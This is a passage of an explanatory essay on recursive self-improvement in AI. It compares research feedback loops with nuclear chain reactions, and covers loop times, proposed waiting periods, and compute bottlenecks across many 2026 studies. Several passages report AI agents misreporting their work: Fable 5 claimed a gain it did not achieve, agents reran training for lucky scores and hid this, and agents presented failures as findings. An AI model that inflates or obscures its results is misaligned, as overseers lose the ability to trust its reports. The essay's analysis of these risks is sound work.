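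虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese overview of recursive self-improvement, finds no public evidence that any improved system is better at making the next improvement. Its strongest example is AIDE², a program that improves the tools and instructions of an automated experimenter. In eight days without supervision, it produced seven successively better versions, which also did better on unfamiliar tasks. Nobody has shown that the later versions would be better at improving another version.

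OpenAI also publishes a self-improvement index, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 per cent and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 41.7 per cent. The index covers tasks such as debugging research systems, tuning training recipes and running experiments, so it measures how well a model can take part in AI research, not how much each improvement adds to the next.

Independence from people is a poor test of criticality. A program whose gains keep halving can run without people forever and never improve much. And, as Burtsev points out, a laboratory where people still make important decisions could be supercritical.

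In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose introspection as a different requirement for a self-improvement loop without people. By introspection they mean an AI's ability to simulate its own workings and the effect of changing them. They compare this to the full description of itself that von Neumann's self-copying machine needed. Such introspection is possible in principle, because a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows that programmers can always write a program that obtains its own complete code and computes with it. They conclude that current language models have only "quasi-introspection", and note that models which revise their own answers without outside feedback usually stop improving after a few rounds and sometimes get worse.

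Introspection may be necessary for a program that must rewrite every part of itself unaided, which is the case their proofs cover. It is much less clear that an AI in a laboratory needs it, because the AI's training code, data and parameters are files that another program can read and change. Human researchers have made language models much better without any introspective access to them.

In Burtsev's account, skills affect both the gain and how much of it reaches the next model, so they matter even though the critical point isn't tied to a fixed level of ability. The practical question is therefore which missing skill limits the process most.

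### Which skill is missing

Programming is no longer the ability that would bring AI to the critical point. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and it handled the engineering well in the best test of complete research projects. For that test, which Salvaggio cites, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the questions behind two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that a model is facing data unlike its training data. For each question, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 worth of model use and time on GPUs, the chips that train AI. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results 2 and 1 on a scale where 6 is a strong accept.

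The agents debugged their own systems and ran hundreds of experiments, although most of the colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents' hypotheses were also good and resembled the authors' own first ideas. But the agents tested these on tiny or artificial datasets, dropped them too soon, and presented the failures as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. An AI reviewer they consulted repeatedly never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of changing their approach, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

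Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew AI had written the papers. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the questions. In both cases the agents had less trouble coming up with ideas than recognizing that the research was going badly and then starting again.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a new post-training technique. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human method that the models had never seen, which trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous count, and 15 per cent after allowing for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although Fable 5 wrote in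 its report that it had.

The comparison is somewhat harsh because it used a human method that had worked. Many human teams with the same GPU time would also have failed to find it. But newer models that already knew of the method still did not fully match it, so the problem was not only a lack of ideas. An agent can write code that runs without being able to make a difficult method work. Both original models also reran nearly identical training to get lucky scores, and their reports obscured this, so people had to check everything.

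*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement by itself. Experienced researchers chose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research, discussed their disagreements and chose again. The test kept 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly. Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers. With only 92 pairs, someone guessing at random would do as well as Fable 5 about 4 per cent of the time. The test also measures only agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposal would work.

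### Where AI already beats researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, obtained a very different result. Their AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten failings, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. Each method ran for about 30 minutes on one GPU and was scored automatically, and the agents used the scores to choose what to try next. For seven of the failings, 28 experienced researchers also proposed methods, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, in an average of 6.4 hours. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own direction.

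The contest was uneven because the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while each winning AI method was the best of about 150. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, noise in the scoring would put the top one more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues say they do not treat the contest as a direct comparison. But trying 150 methods is also a real advantage of AI, because an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher about $150, and this brute force could in principle make up for poor judgement.

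Brute force does not explain everything, though. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments when each experiment uses up a limited budget. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI, the same one in every run, writes the code. The study compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight research problems, taking the best human attempt at each as the standard. The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score, or about 40 hours to the model's 17. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even at the low end the model needed less computing than the experts.

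On this measure, the leading models have doubled their advantage about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, which show how far they get regardless of how much computing they use, have doubled only every 14.6 months. The speed at which models reach expert-level results is therefore improving much faster than their ability to exceed those results.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their estimate into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The probability that better research taste alone could cause runaway growth rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive, and it assumes that skill on their eight problems carries over to research at leading laboratories.

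That assumption is doubtful because Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems and chose ones with quick, clear feedback. Kirgis and colleagues left the agents to decide what would count as an answer. Some of the difference between the results may also come from progress in the models, since the agents in the earlier study used an older model than Opus 5.5. But across all these tests, AI does best when people have already turned a research goal into a score.

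Research without a score requires several kinds of judgement, and AI is worse at some than at others. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on research published through 2025, with the papers that people in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals matched the human papers better in general direction than in concrete approach. An excellent idea that nobody else had would score poorly on this comparison, so experts also reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them. They rated the AI proposals furthest behind on chance of success, and ideas that no human paper shared did worst.

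*IdeaTaste* therefore places the main weakness in turning a direction into a workable plan. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) places it earlier, in forming questions that matter. Its agent chose its own questions and completed five papers without research help from people, but AI reviewers rated the papers low on novelty and on how widely the findings applied. These results are compatible, because an agent can choose a sensible topic and still ask a minor question about it, or ask a good question and plan a poor study.

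### What the results imply for each proposal

Programming skill alone now looks insufficient for most kinds of research, because models that write code very well still could not rescue a failing project or reproduce an invention. Results from the agents in Chen and colleagues' study show that it could be enough for problems that are easy to score automatically, where large numbers of attempts can replace good judgement. It is therefore crucial how much of AI progress consists of such problems, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading laboratories depends on open-ended research.

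Bostrom's proposal has become hard to apply. AI is already better than its builders at some parts of AI design, such as choosing experiments on a well-defined problem, and worse at others, such as knowing when to abandon an approach. There may be no particular day when it becomes better at AI design as a whole, in which case the pre-criticality phase would have no clear end.

Human-level research ability best fits the evidence about what AI is missing, but it is probably too strict a condition for criticality, because people can supply the judgement that AI lacks. Chen and colleagues suggest that people build the tests, AI searches for methods, and people refine the best ones. Checking could then become the bottleneck. If AI produces ten times as many results and people have to verify each one because the reports are unreliable, much of the gain will never reach the next model.

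A loop without people is the furthest from what anyone has shown. The agents that beat the 28 researchers were improving models far smaller than the one they ran on, and people had designed the tests. Unreliable reports would also do more harm in an unsupervised loop, because each generation would build on any inflated results from the one before.

None of these tests measures R_AI, so they can't refute Burtsev's view that the critical point has no fixed level. He notes that research benchmarks test parts of the feedback loop but do not show how much a more able AI increases the productivity of later research. The uneven results do favour his view over the idea of a single level, since the same model can be well above the human standard on one part of research and well below it on another.

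The value of each missing skill also depends on which skills AI already has. In the earlier table's project, where coding used to take 80 per cent of the time, doing all the other work twice as fast would speed up the project by 11 per cent without AI. Once coding is ten times as fast, the same improvement speeds it up by 56 per cent. Better judgement is therefore worth far more now that coding is fast, and the last skill AI acquires could have an unusually large effect, even if it would have made little difference had it come first.

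## How fast growth would be past the critical point

An AI research process with a multiplication factor above 1 could still grow slowly, because its speed also depends on the generation time, or how long each round of improvement takes. If the factor is 1.1, so that each round is 1.1 times as large as the last, and a round takes a week, the rounds double in size in a little over seven weeks. Doubling takes three years if the factor is 2 but each round takes three years.

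*Delayed Neutrons* (Pesce, 2026) similarly argues that calling AI's growth compound interest should not comfort anyone, because growth is slow or fast only relative to how quickly people can respond to it. Savings that grow by 7 per cent a year double in about ten years, but at 7 per cent a minute they double in about ten minutes.

### Quick and slow improvements

AI development has fast and slow ways of turning one improvement into another, much as Fermi's pile had prompt and delayed neutrons. Redesigning an AI agent's scaffold (the prompts and tools around the model) and fine-tuning (training an existing model a little further) are fast, like prompt neutrons. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an agent can redesign its own scaffold in seconds. Fine-tuning took about half an hour per attempt on the small models in Chen and colleagues' study,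 though it takes longer on large ones.

Some steps in AI development are slow and so resemble delayed neutrons. Pretraining, the long first stage of training that produces a new model, takes months, and large experiments can also be slow. Pesce estimates that a chip factory takes three to four years to build and that its power supply takes longer. Ord thinks that developing a successor to the most advanced current method of printing chips would take decades. Human review takes as long as people decide it should.

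In Yudkowsky's sense, an AI is "prompt critical" if it can keep growing without waiting for new chip factories. This would require k to be above 1 when counting only the quick routes to self-improvement.

A simple example shows how much the mix matters. Suppose an improvement leads to q further improvements through fine-tuning, which takes a week, and s through new training runs, which take 26 weeks. If the pace of improvement multiplies by m every week, then

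q/m + s/m²⁶ = 1.

In every row of the table, q and s add up to 1.2, so the overall k is the same.

| Through fine-tuning, q | Through training runs, s | Time for the pace to double |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 99 weeks |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 47 weeks |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 21 weeks |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 13 weeks |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 7 weeks |

The process becomes prompt critical in the fourth row, but growth doesn't speed up abruptly there. Prompt criticality matters more in a reactor, where the average delayed neutron takes more than 10,000 times as long to arrive as a prompt one. Here the slow route takes only 26 times as long as the quick one. If the slow route involved chip factories and took three years, the doubling time in the second row would rise from 47 weeks to about five years. In the last row it would still be about seven weeks, because a process that can grow on quick improvements alone depends very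 little on the slow ones.

The quick routes probably could not keep k above 1 for long, though. Delayed and prompt neutrons split nuclei in the same way, but better instructions given to a model cannot substitute for a better model. Ord expects an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold to run out of gains soon if the underlying model stays the same. Each new model might then bring a burst of quick improvements, followed by a wait for the next training run. An AI that could keep improving its own parameters during use would be a better candidate for prompt criticality.

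### How much a shorter loop helps

When the recursive reproduction number, R_AI, is above 1, a laboratory's small lead in capability grows. Burtsev derives a limit on how fast:

growth rate = ln(R_AI)/τ,

where τ is the time an improvement takes to come back as more productive research. The lead can grow at most R_AI-fold on each trip round the loop. If R_AI is 1.5 and a trip takes half a year, the rate is 0.405/0.5, or 0.81 a year, and the lead doubles in about 10 months. If a trip takes a tenth of a year, the lead doubles in about 2 months.

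A laboratory gets near this limit only when research is already moving very fast. The faster the research, the sooner a lead would fade without AI's help. The table, calculated from Burtsev's equation with R_AI at 1.5, shows how long a lead takes to double at different rates of fading.

| How long a lead would last without AI's help | Doubling time, half-year loop | Doubling time, loop of a tenth of a year |
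|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 18 years | 17 years |
| 1 year | 28 months | 19 months |
| 5 weeks | 12 months | 4 months |
| Almost no time (the limit) | 10 months | 2 months |

The top row matches the start of Burtsev's run with a gain of 6, when R_AI is 1.5. Making the loop five times shorter saves less than a year in that row, because research is so slow that the delay hardly matters. In the bottom row, the same change makes growth five times faster. Delays therefore slow growth only a little at first but much more later, when people are more likely to need the slowdown.

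The half-year loop is Burtsev's assumption. He also assumed a loop of 0.3 years for laboratories that don't share their work and a full year for improvements that have to spread between rival blocs.

### Why a fixed loop time rules out infinite growth

Ord shows that technology can reach infinity in the economists' equation only because the equation treats improvement as continuous. Real AI improves in steps, since someone has to finish a new model or tool before it can help build the next one.

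Let A be the AI's ability after some number of rounds, and suppose the next round adds an amount f(A), which depends on that ability:

next A = A + f(A).

If every round takes the same time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so ability on that date is finite, however steeply f rises. Suppose f(A) is A² and A starts at 1. In the continuous version, A reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each round instead adds A² in a single step, A goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The number of digits roughly doubles each round, but A never becomes infinite. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

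Infinite growth therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord proves that it happens only when two conditions hold, and always when both do:

- The lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many ever-shorter steps.
- The gains add up to more than any limit. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

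Gains can meet the second condition even if they stay the same size or shrink as slowly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. But if the rounds don't shorten fast enough, no increase in the gains can make up for it.

Ord illustrates this with an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In it, AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point the computers would be infinitely fast. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speed does not have to double each time. The total time is still finite if the tenth generation of computers is 100 times as fast as the first and the hundredth is 10,000 times as fast, but it grows without limit if they are only 10 and 100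 times as fast.

Now suppose that nobody can produce a new generation of chips in less than three months. The first four doublings in speed take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, and every later one also takes 3 months. After four years the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, and from then on their speed follows ordinary exponential growth, rising 16-fold each year.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that loop times can shrink to zero. He describes an explosion in which they have a minimum as a series of phases. At first, human research drives exponential growth. As AI does more of the work, the loop gets shorter and the growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential. Once the loop can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate than people alone could achieve. Finally, growth levels off as AI nears some ceiling on its ability.

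These phases assume that each round improves AI by a constant percentage. If each round adds a constant amount instead, growth becomes linear once the rounds stop getting shorter. If the percentage keeps rising, growth can stay faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity.

The theorem is about whether growth reaches infinity, which is a very different question from how soon it becomes dangerous. Ord compares two imaginary processes, both of which can start with an ability of 1 and a first round of one year. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies ability, A, by 2^A. Ability never reaches infinity, but after 25 months it is a number with 620 digits. In the second, the nth round takes very slightly less time, (1/n)^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to ability. Ability does reach infinity after about a century, but after 25 months it has risen only to about 3.

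Ord similarly warns that AI could easily make growth too fast for people to manage, even if growth never becomes infinite. If AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

A measure of performance can also become infinite while a machine's abilities remain narrow. A machine's average time between errors becomes infinite when it stops making errors, even if it has mastered only a few tasks. Ord gives a similar example using METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task an AI can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean the AI was perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's test, but it might still be bad at others.

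### Do delays keep AI governable?

In Pesce's view, recursive self-improvement has already begun, but delays keep it slow enough for institutions to govern. Training and construction take time, and people add further delays when they insist on approving an AI's goals, any loosening of its tests and any expansion of what it may do. But he thinks these delays are shrinking, because researchers are building systems that improve during use, and any company that waits for approval can fall behind a rival that does not.

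Pesce calls a system that retrains continuously and needs nobody's approval a "prompt-critical configuration". He wants insurers to conduct a "delayed-neutron audit", in which they check how many months pass between a system's generations and how many human signatures its next version requires. He says they should refuse to insure a prompt-critical system at any price. He prefers insurers because they can change a premium quickly, while parliaments take years to change a law. He admits that insurance can't constrain those who don't buy it, including armies and governments.

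The comparison with delayed neutrons is weakest on how permanent the delays are. No one can change how long uranium's fission fragments take to decay, but AI developers can shorten their delays by engineering, for instance by having AI find ways to train its successor faster. This supports Pesce's worry that the delays will not last. Governments, however, can lengthen a delay by passing a rule.

Delays add up only when an improvement has to go through all of them, so Pesce is wrong to combine them into a single cycle time. If an AI needs a week of fine-tuning and then a month of review, the loop takes five weeks. A chip factory that takes three years to build doesn't slow that loop, because the construction happens in parallel. In the earlier table, once fine-tuning alone could sustain growth, the length of the slow route hardly mattered. A short mandatory review may therefore slow AI more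 than a long delay that some improvements can avoid.

Delayed neutrons make a reactor's power rise slowly enough to control only while operators keep the reactor below prompt critical. Nobody knows where the corresponding limit is for AI, and nobody is keeping AI development below it.

AI may already be changing too fast for institutions to keep up. Pesce says that training takes months, while parliaments and regulators take years. At those speeds, several generations of AI can appear before a law covers the first. Insurers might be fast enough, but Pesce acknowledges that they have little loss data for setting prices.

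### Adding a delay on purpose

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in research on later models, which would lengthen the loop.

A waiting period delays one improvement's contribution to the next without changing its size, so in Burtsev's model it can slow a supercritical process but cannot make it subcritical. Amodei calls the wait "a control rod", but it is more like a delayed neutron, because a control rod lowers k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes.

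Adding a wait of 60 to 90 days to each loop would slow fast loops the most. With R_AI at 1.5 and a half-year loop, the wait would raise the shortest possible doubling time of a lead from 10 months to 14 or 15. With a loop of a tenth of a year, it would raise that doubling time from 2 months to between 5 and 7. The wait would also set a minimum loop time, which by Ord's theorem would rule out infinite growth.

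All this assumes that every improvement has to wait. Under Amodei's proposal most would not, because researchers could keep using the previous model and improving its prompts and tools. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. In the forecast, a 60-day wait after each frontier model delayed superintelligence by about four months in total, because the model already in use was only slightly worse than the one on hold. In an earlier essay, Amodei hoped that slowing AI might provide "an extra year or two".

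Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. That would lengthen a half-year loop by 8 per cent and a loop of a tenth of a year by 38 per cent, again assuming that every improvement had to wait. In the AI Futures Project's model, it delays superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models would be enough to reach a critical level of ability after recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits would add only 84 days, even if all work stopped during each one.

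The criticism is fair if Anthropic intends the 14-day wait to make AI safe, but Amodei describes it as a small first step. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports him as saying that the wait could grow over time. A longer wait would still do little unless it also restricted research with the previous model.

### How long the loop takes now

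The effect of any wait depends on how long the loop already takes, and AI companies publish very little about that. Some of the best clues come from a chart of how well Anthropic's models predict text. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, released it in December 2026 and offered it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) as a contribution to shared limits on AI progress. The chart ends with three unreleased models, which a Chinese news article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), dates to August, September and November.

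The gaps between those models are about one month and two months, but the loop could be much longer. A company can develop several models at once, just as a factory can finish a car every minute although each car takes a day to build. If every model took six months and Anthropic started a new one each month, a model finished in November would have been started in May, and only models finished by then could have helped throughout its development. The loop could also be shorter than the gaps if researchers use a partly trained model or improve its tools between versions.

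Anthropic's decision to push its next model back to January offers another clue. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial". That would be odd if new models took years, but it fits a two-month cycle as well as a six-month one.

Ord recommends requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later training in which models practise on problems with checkable answers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three other measures: how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee the AI's actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Outside evaluators can see more but cannot always publish what they see. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research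 at Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

That leaves a wide range of possible speeds. At Burtsev's limit, with R_AI at 1.5, a lead would double about five times a year if the loop takes six weeks, and just over once a year if it takes six months.

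## What would limit or control the growth

### How chain reactions end

Every chain reaction eventually stops growing because something brings k back to 1 or below. In most power reactors, heat does this first. As the fuel warms, its uranium-238 captures more neutrons. The cooling water also expands and slows fewer neutrons to the speeds at which they readily split uranium-235. A small rise in power therefore lowers k, and the power settles at a new level.

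Over months, fission also uses up the fuel. Operators start with more uranium than they need and hold k at 1 with neutron absorbers, which they gradually remove. When they have none left to remove, they have to refuel.

The chain reaction in a bomb stops because the bomb blows itself apart. As the core expands, more neutrons escape without hitting a nucleus, and k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, drops below 1 within about a millionth of a second. The Hiroshima bomb had split less than 2 per cent of its uranium by then, which was enough to destroy the city.

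### Three reactors that went past prompt critical

TRIGA research reactors are designed to go past prompt critical safely. Their fuel is a mixture of uranium and zirconium hydride, so the hydrogen that slows the neutrons warms up with the fuel. Hot hydrogen speeds some neutrons up again, and fast neutrons are less likely to split uranium. Each degree of warming therefore lowers k by about 0.0001.

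To produce a pulse, operators shoot a control rod out of the core. In a large pulse, k jumps to about 1.021, which is three dollars above critical, or two dollars past prompt critical. The power doubles every few thousandths of a second and passes 1,000 megawatts, in a reactor that normally runs at about one megawatt. Warming the fuel by 140 degrees lowers k by 0.014, which is enough that prompt neutrons alone can no longer sustain the reaction. The power then falls as fast as it rose, while the fuel warms by about another 140 degrees but stays far below the temperature that would damage it. The pulse is over in a few hundredths of a second, before anyone could intervene.

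SL-1, a small US Army reactor in Idaho, reached nearly the same k with a very different result. On 3 January 1961, an operator doing maintenance lifted the central control rod about 20 inches, when the job called for about 4. This raised k to roughly 1.024. The fuel contained little uranium-238, which captures more neutrons as it heats, so k fell only when the water boiled and the middle of the core broke up. By then the reactor had reached nearly 20,000 megawatts, more than 6,000 times the power it was built for. The burst of steam killed all three men present.

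At Chernobyl in 1986, heat raised k instead of lowering it. Graphite slowed the neutrons and the cooling water mainly absorbed them, so when water turned to steam, more neutrons survived to cause fissions. Operators were running the reactor at low power with nearly all the control rods out. When they pressed the shutdown button, rods entered the core with graphite sections at the front, which at first raised k further. Within seconds the power rose to many times its normal maximum, and explosions destroyed the reactor.

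### How narrow the margin is

In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that only about 0.65 per cent separates a reactor producing a useful amount of power from one that explodes. That is the distance between critical and prompt critical in uranium-235. (It was nearer 0.5 per cent at Chernobyl, where some of the fuel had turned into plutonium.) But TRIGA reactors go three times that far above critical and survive. What happens past prompt critical depends on whether heat lowers k, and how soon.

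A reactor can run steadily at half a watt or at three billion watts, with k at exactly 1 in both cases. Operators raise k slightly to increase the power, then return it to 1. A reactor therefore doesn't have to get close to exploding before it becomes useful, although the claim suggests that it does. If k rises too far, the reactor produces a steam explosion or a fire, which can be terrible but is far smaller than the explosion of a bomb, where k for prompt neutrons is more than 2.

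Yudkowsky and Soares know about heat feedback. They write that a pile whose builders had not allowed for it would have kept heating up until its graphite burned or its uranium melted. Fermi's pile would probably have stopped well short of that. Its k was only 0.0006 above 1. If k fell by 0.00002 for each degree the uranium warmed, which is roughly right for natural uranium, a rise of 30 degrees would have stopped the growth. The 0.65 per cent threshold does matter for anyone controlling a reactor by hand, because they no longer have time to react once k exceeds 1 by more than that.

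The margin between criticality and prompt criticality is narrow only because so few neutrons are delayed. If delayed neutrons cause a share d of further fissions, the reactor becomes prompt critical when k reaches 1/(1 − d). For uranium-235, d is about 0.65 per cent, so the threshold is about 1.0065. For AI, d would be the share of further improvement that comes from slow routes such as new training runs or chip factories. If that share were half, k would have to reach 2 before quick improvements could sustain growth without the slow ones. Nobody has measured d for AI, but there is no reason to expect it to be as small as it is for uranium-235.

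### What could bring k down in AI

Frontier hardening, the growing difficulty of finding improvements once the easy ones are taken, resembles fuel depletion more than the effect of heat on a reactor. When heat lowers a reactor's multiplication factor, k, cooling restores it, whereas AI researchers cannot discover the same easy improvement twice. A breakthrough that opened up new easy improvements would be like refuelling.

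Chan and colleagues doubt that hardening would be enough to prevent an explosion. They cite estimates of the returns to research effort in three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. The estimates rest on limited data from a period when people did nearly all the research, and on the assumption that nothing else runs short.

A shortage of data might limit the growth. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress, and people may not be able to provide training demonstrations of tasks they cannot do themselves. Training on problems with checkable answers partly solves this in mathematics and coding. The method also suits AI research, since an agent can test a change and see whether it helps, but it suits biology less well because experiments there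 are slow and expensive.

The loop might therefore keep running in some fields and stall in others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. Only the narrow abilities feed back into AI research, so their improvement could accelerate while that of the broad ones did not.

Some methods also have a natural ceiling. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as fast on that chip. AI may also run out of known ideas to combine. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions in their test of research judgement by originality. Most tuned or combined published methods, some altered one, and none contained a newly invented component. A search through about 1,600 more experiments from the best runs also found no inventions. But the human experts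 in the test didn't invent anything either, so 40 hours on one GPU may be too little to invent something new.

Shortages of electricity and chips could also limit growth. Burtsev models a case in which a laboratory works out how to build a better system before it has enough hardware to run it. This delays the system without necessarily changing R_AI, his counterpart of k. In his example, reaching the "ASI" level takes 100 times as much computing as reaching the "AGI" level, and capacity grows by 28 per cent a year. A laboratory with twice the capacity it needs for AGI must wait almost 16 years to have enough for ASI. Without the hardware limit, his weakly supercritical case takes about 12 years.

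Actual capacity is growing much faster than that. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total AI computing power is growing 3.3-fold a year, which would cut the 16-year wait to a little over three years. They doubt this pace can last. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and the economy may not grow fast enough to pay for much larger ones.

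### Whether research labour can replace computing power

The most important dispute about limits is over the computing power needed for experiments. AI could supply millions of researchers, but if they all have to wait for the same chips, most of their work will be wasted. This limit would act somewhat like heat in a reactor, tightening as research sped up and easing when more chips arrived.

Economists describe the problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If L is research labour and C is computing power, both set to 1 today, a standard formula for the pace of research is

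pace = [½ × C^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

When σ is below 1 and C stays fixed, the pace cannot exceed 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times today's, however much labour AI adds. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × L, so the pace has no upper limit as L grows. The table shows how many times faster research would go with the same computing power.

| σ | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour | Ceiling |
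|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | None |

Epoch AI pointed out that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and equipment in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If the same were true of AI research, it could not go more than about six times as fast as today without more chips.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues against applying such estimates to AI, because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to equipment varied by a factor of about two, whereas AI could raise it by many factors of ten. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers could become smarter and think faster as well. More efficient algorithms would let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips.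 Researchers would also switch to whichever method needed the least computing, so one good way round the shortage would be enough. The note concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, as the table shows, the shortage would matter little at first and a great deal later.

A few months later, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If computing and researchers can easily replace each other, firms should have responded by using far more computing per employee. They did, and Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58.

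Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest AI models. Each calculation had become cheaper, but the largest AI models had grown so much that each of these experiments cost more. Their estimate of σ was now −0.10. A negative σ is impossible, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

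The two results point to opposite conclusions. With σ above 1, growth speeds up if the returns parameter r is above 1, as in the simpler model without computing limits. With σ below 1, growth keeps speeding up only if ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always one-third of the computing used for training. In the second model, this means assuming that the number of large experiments a firm could run never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much computing as its final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results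 if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

Forethought had already objected to the second model. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so researchers could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size, yet progress in algorithms did not slow down. This is a good argument against a σ of zero, but it doesn't rule out a milder shortage, because the laboratories were also hiring rapidly.

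Later papers have not settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence "mixed". The open question is whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments to predict what will work in large models. They can already predict some things this way, such as how a model's performance improves with its size.

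Jaffe and Sherburn's test provides some newer evidence that thinking can replace computing. Besides the comparison in which the best model needed less than half the experts' GPU time, they made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran. It then needed about 28 per cent less GPU time to reach the same results, although the uncertainty range included no improvement, and the total cost rose by 53 per cent. They also asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments, since nobody has to run an experiment whose result they can predict. The best models had closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. But all these experiments were small, so they provide little evidence about whether large ones are indispensable.

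A laboratory could test how much staff and computing each limit progress by giving some teams extra researchers, others extra computing, and comparing the results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this experiment but note that it would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

### A limit far above the human level

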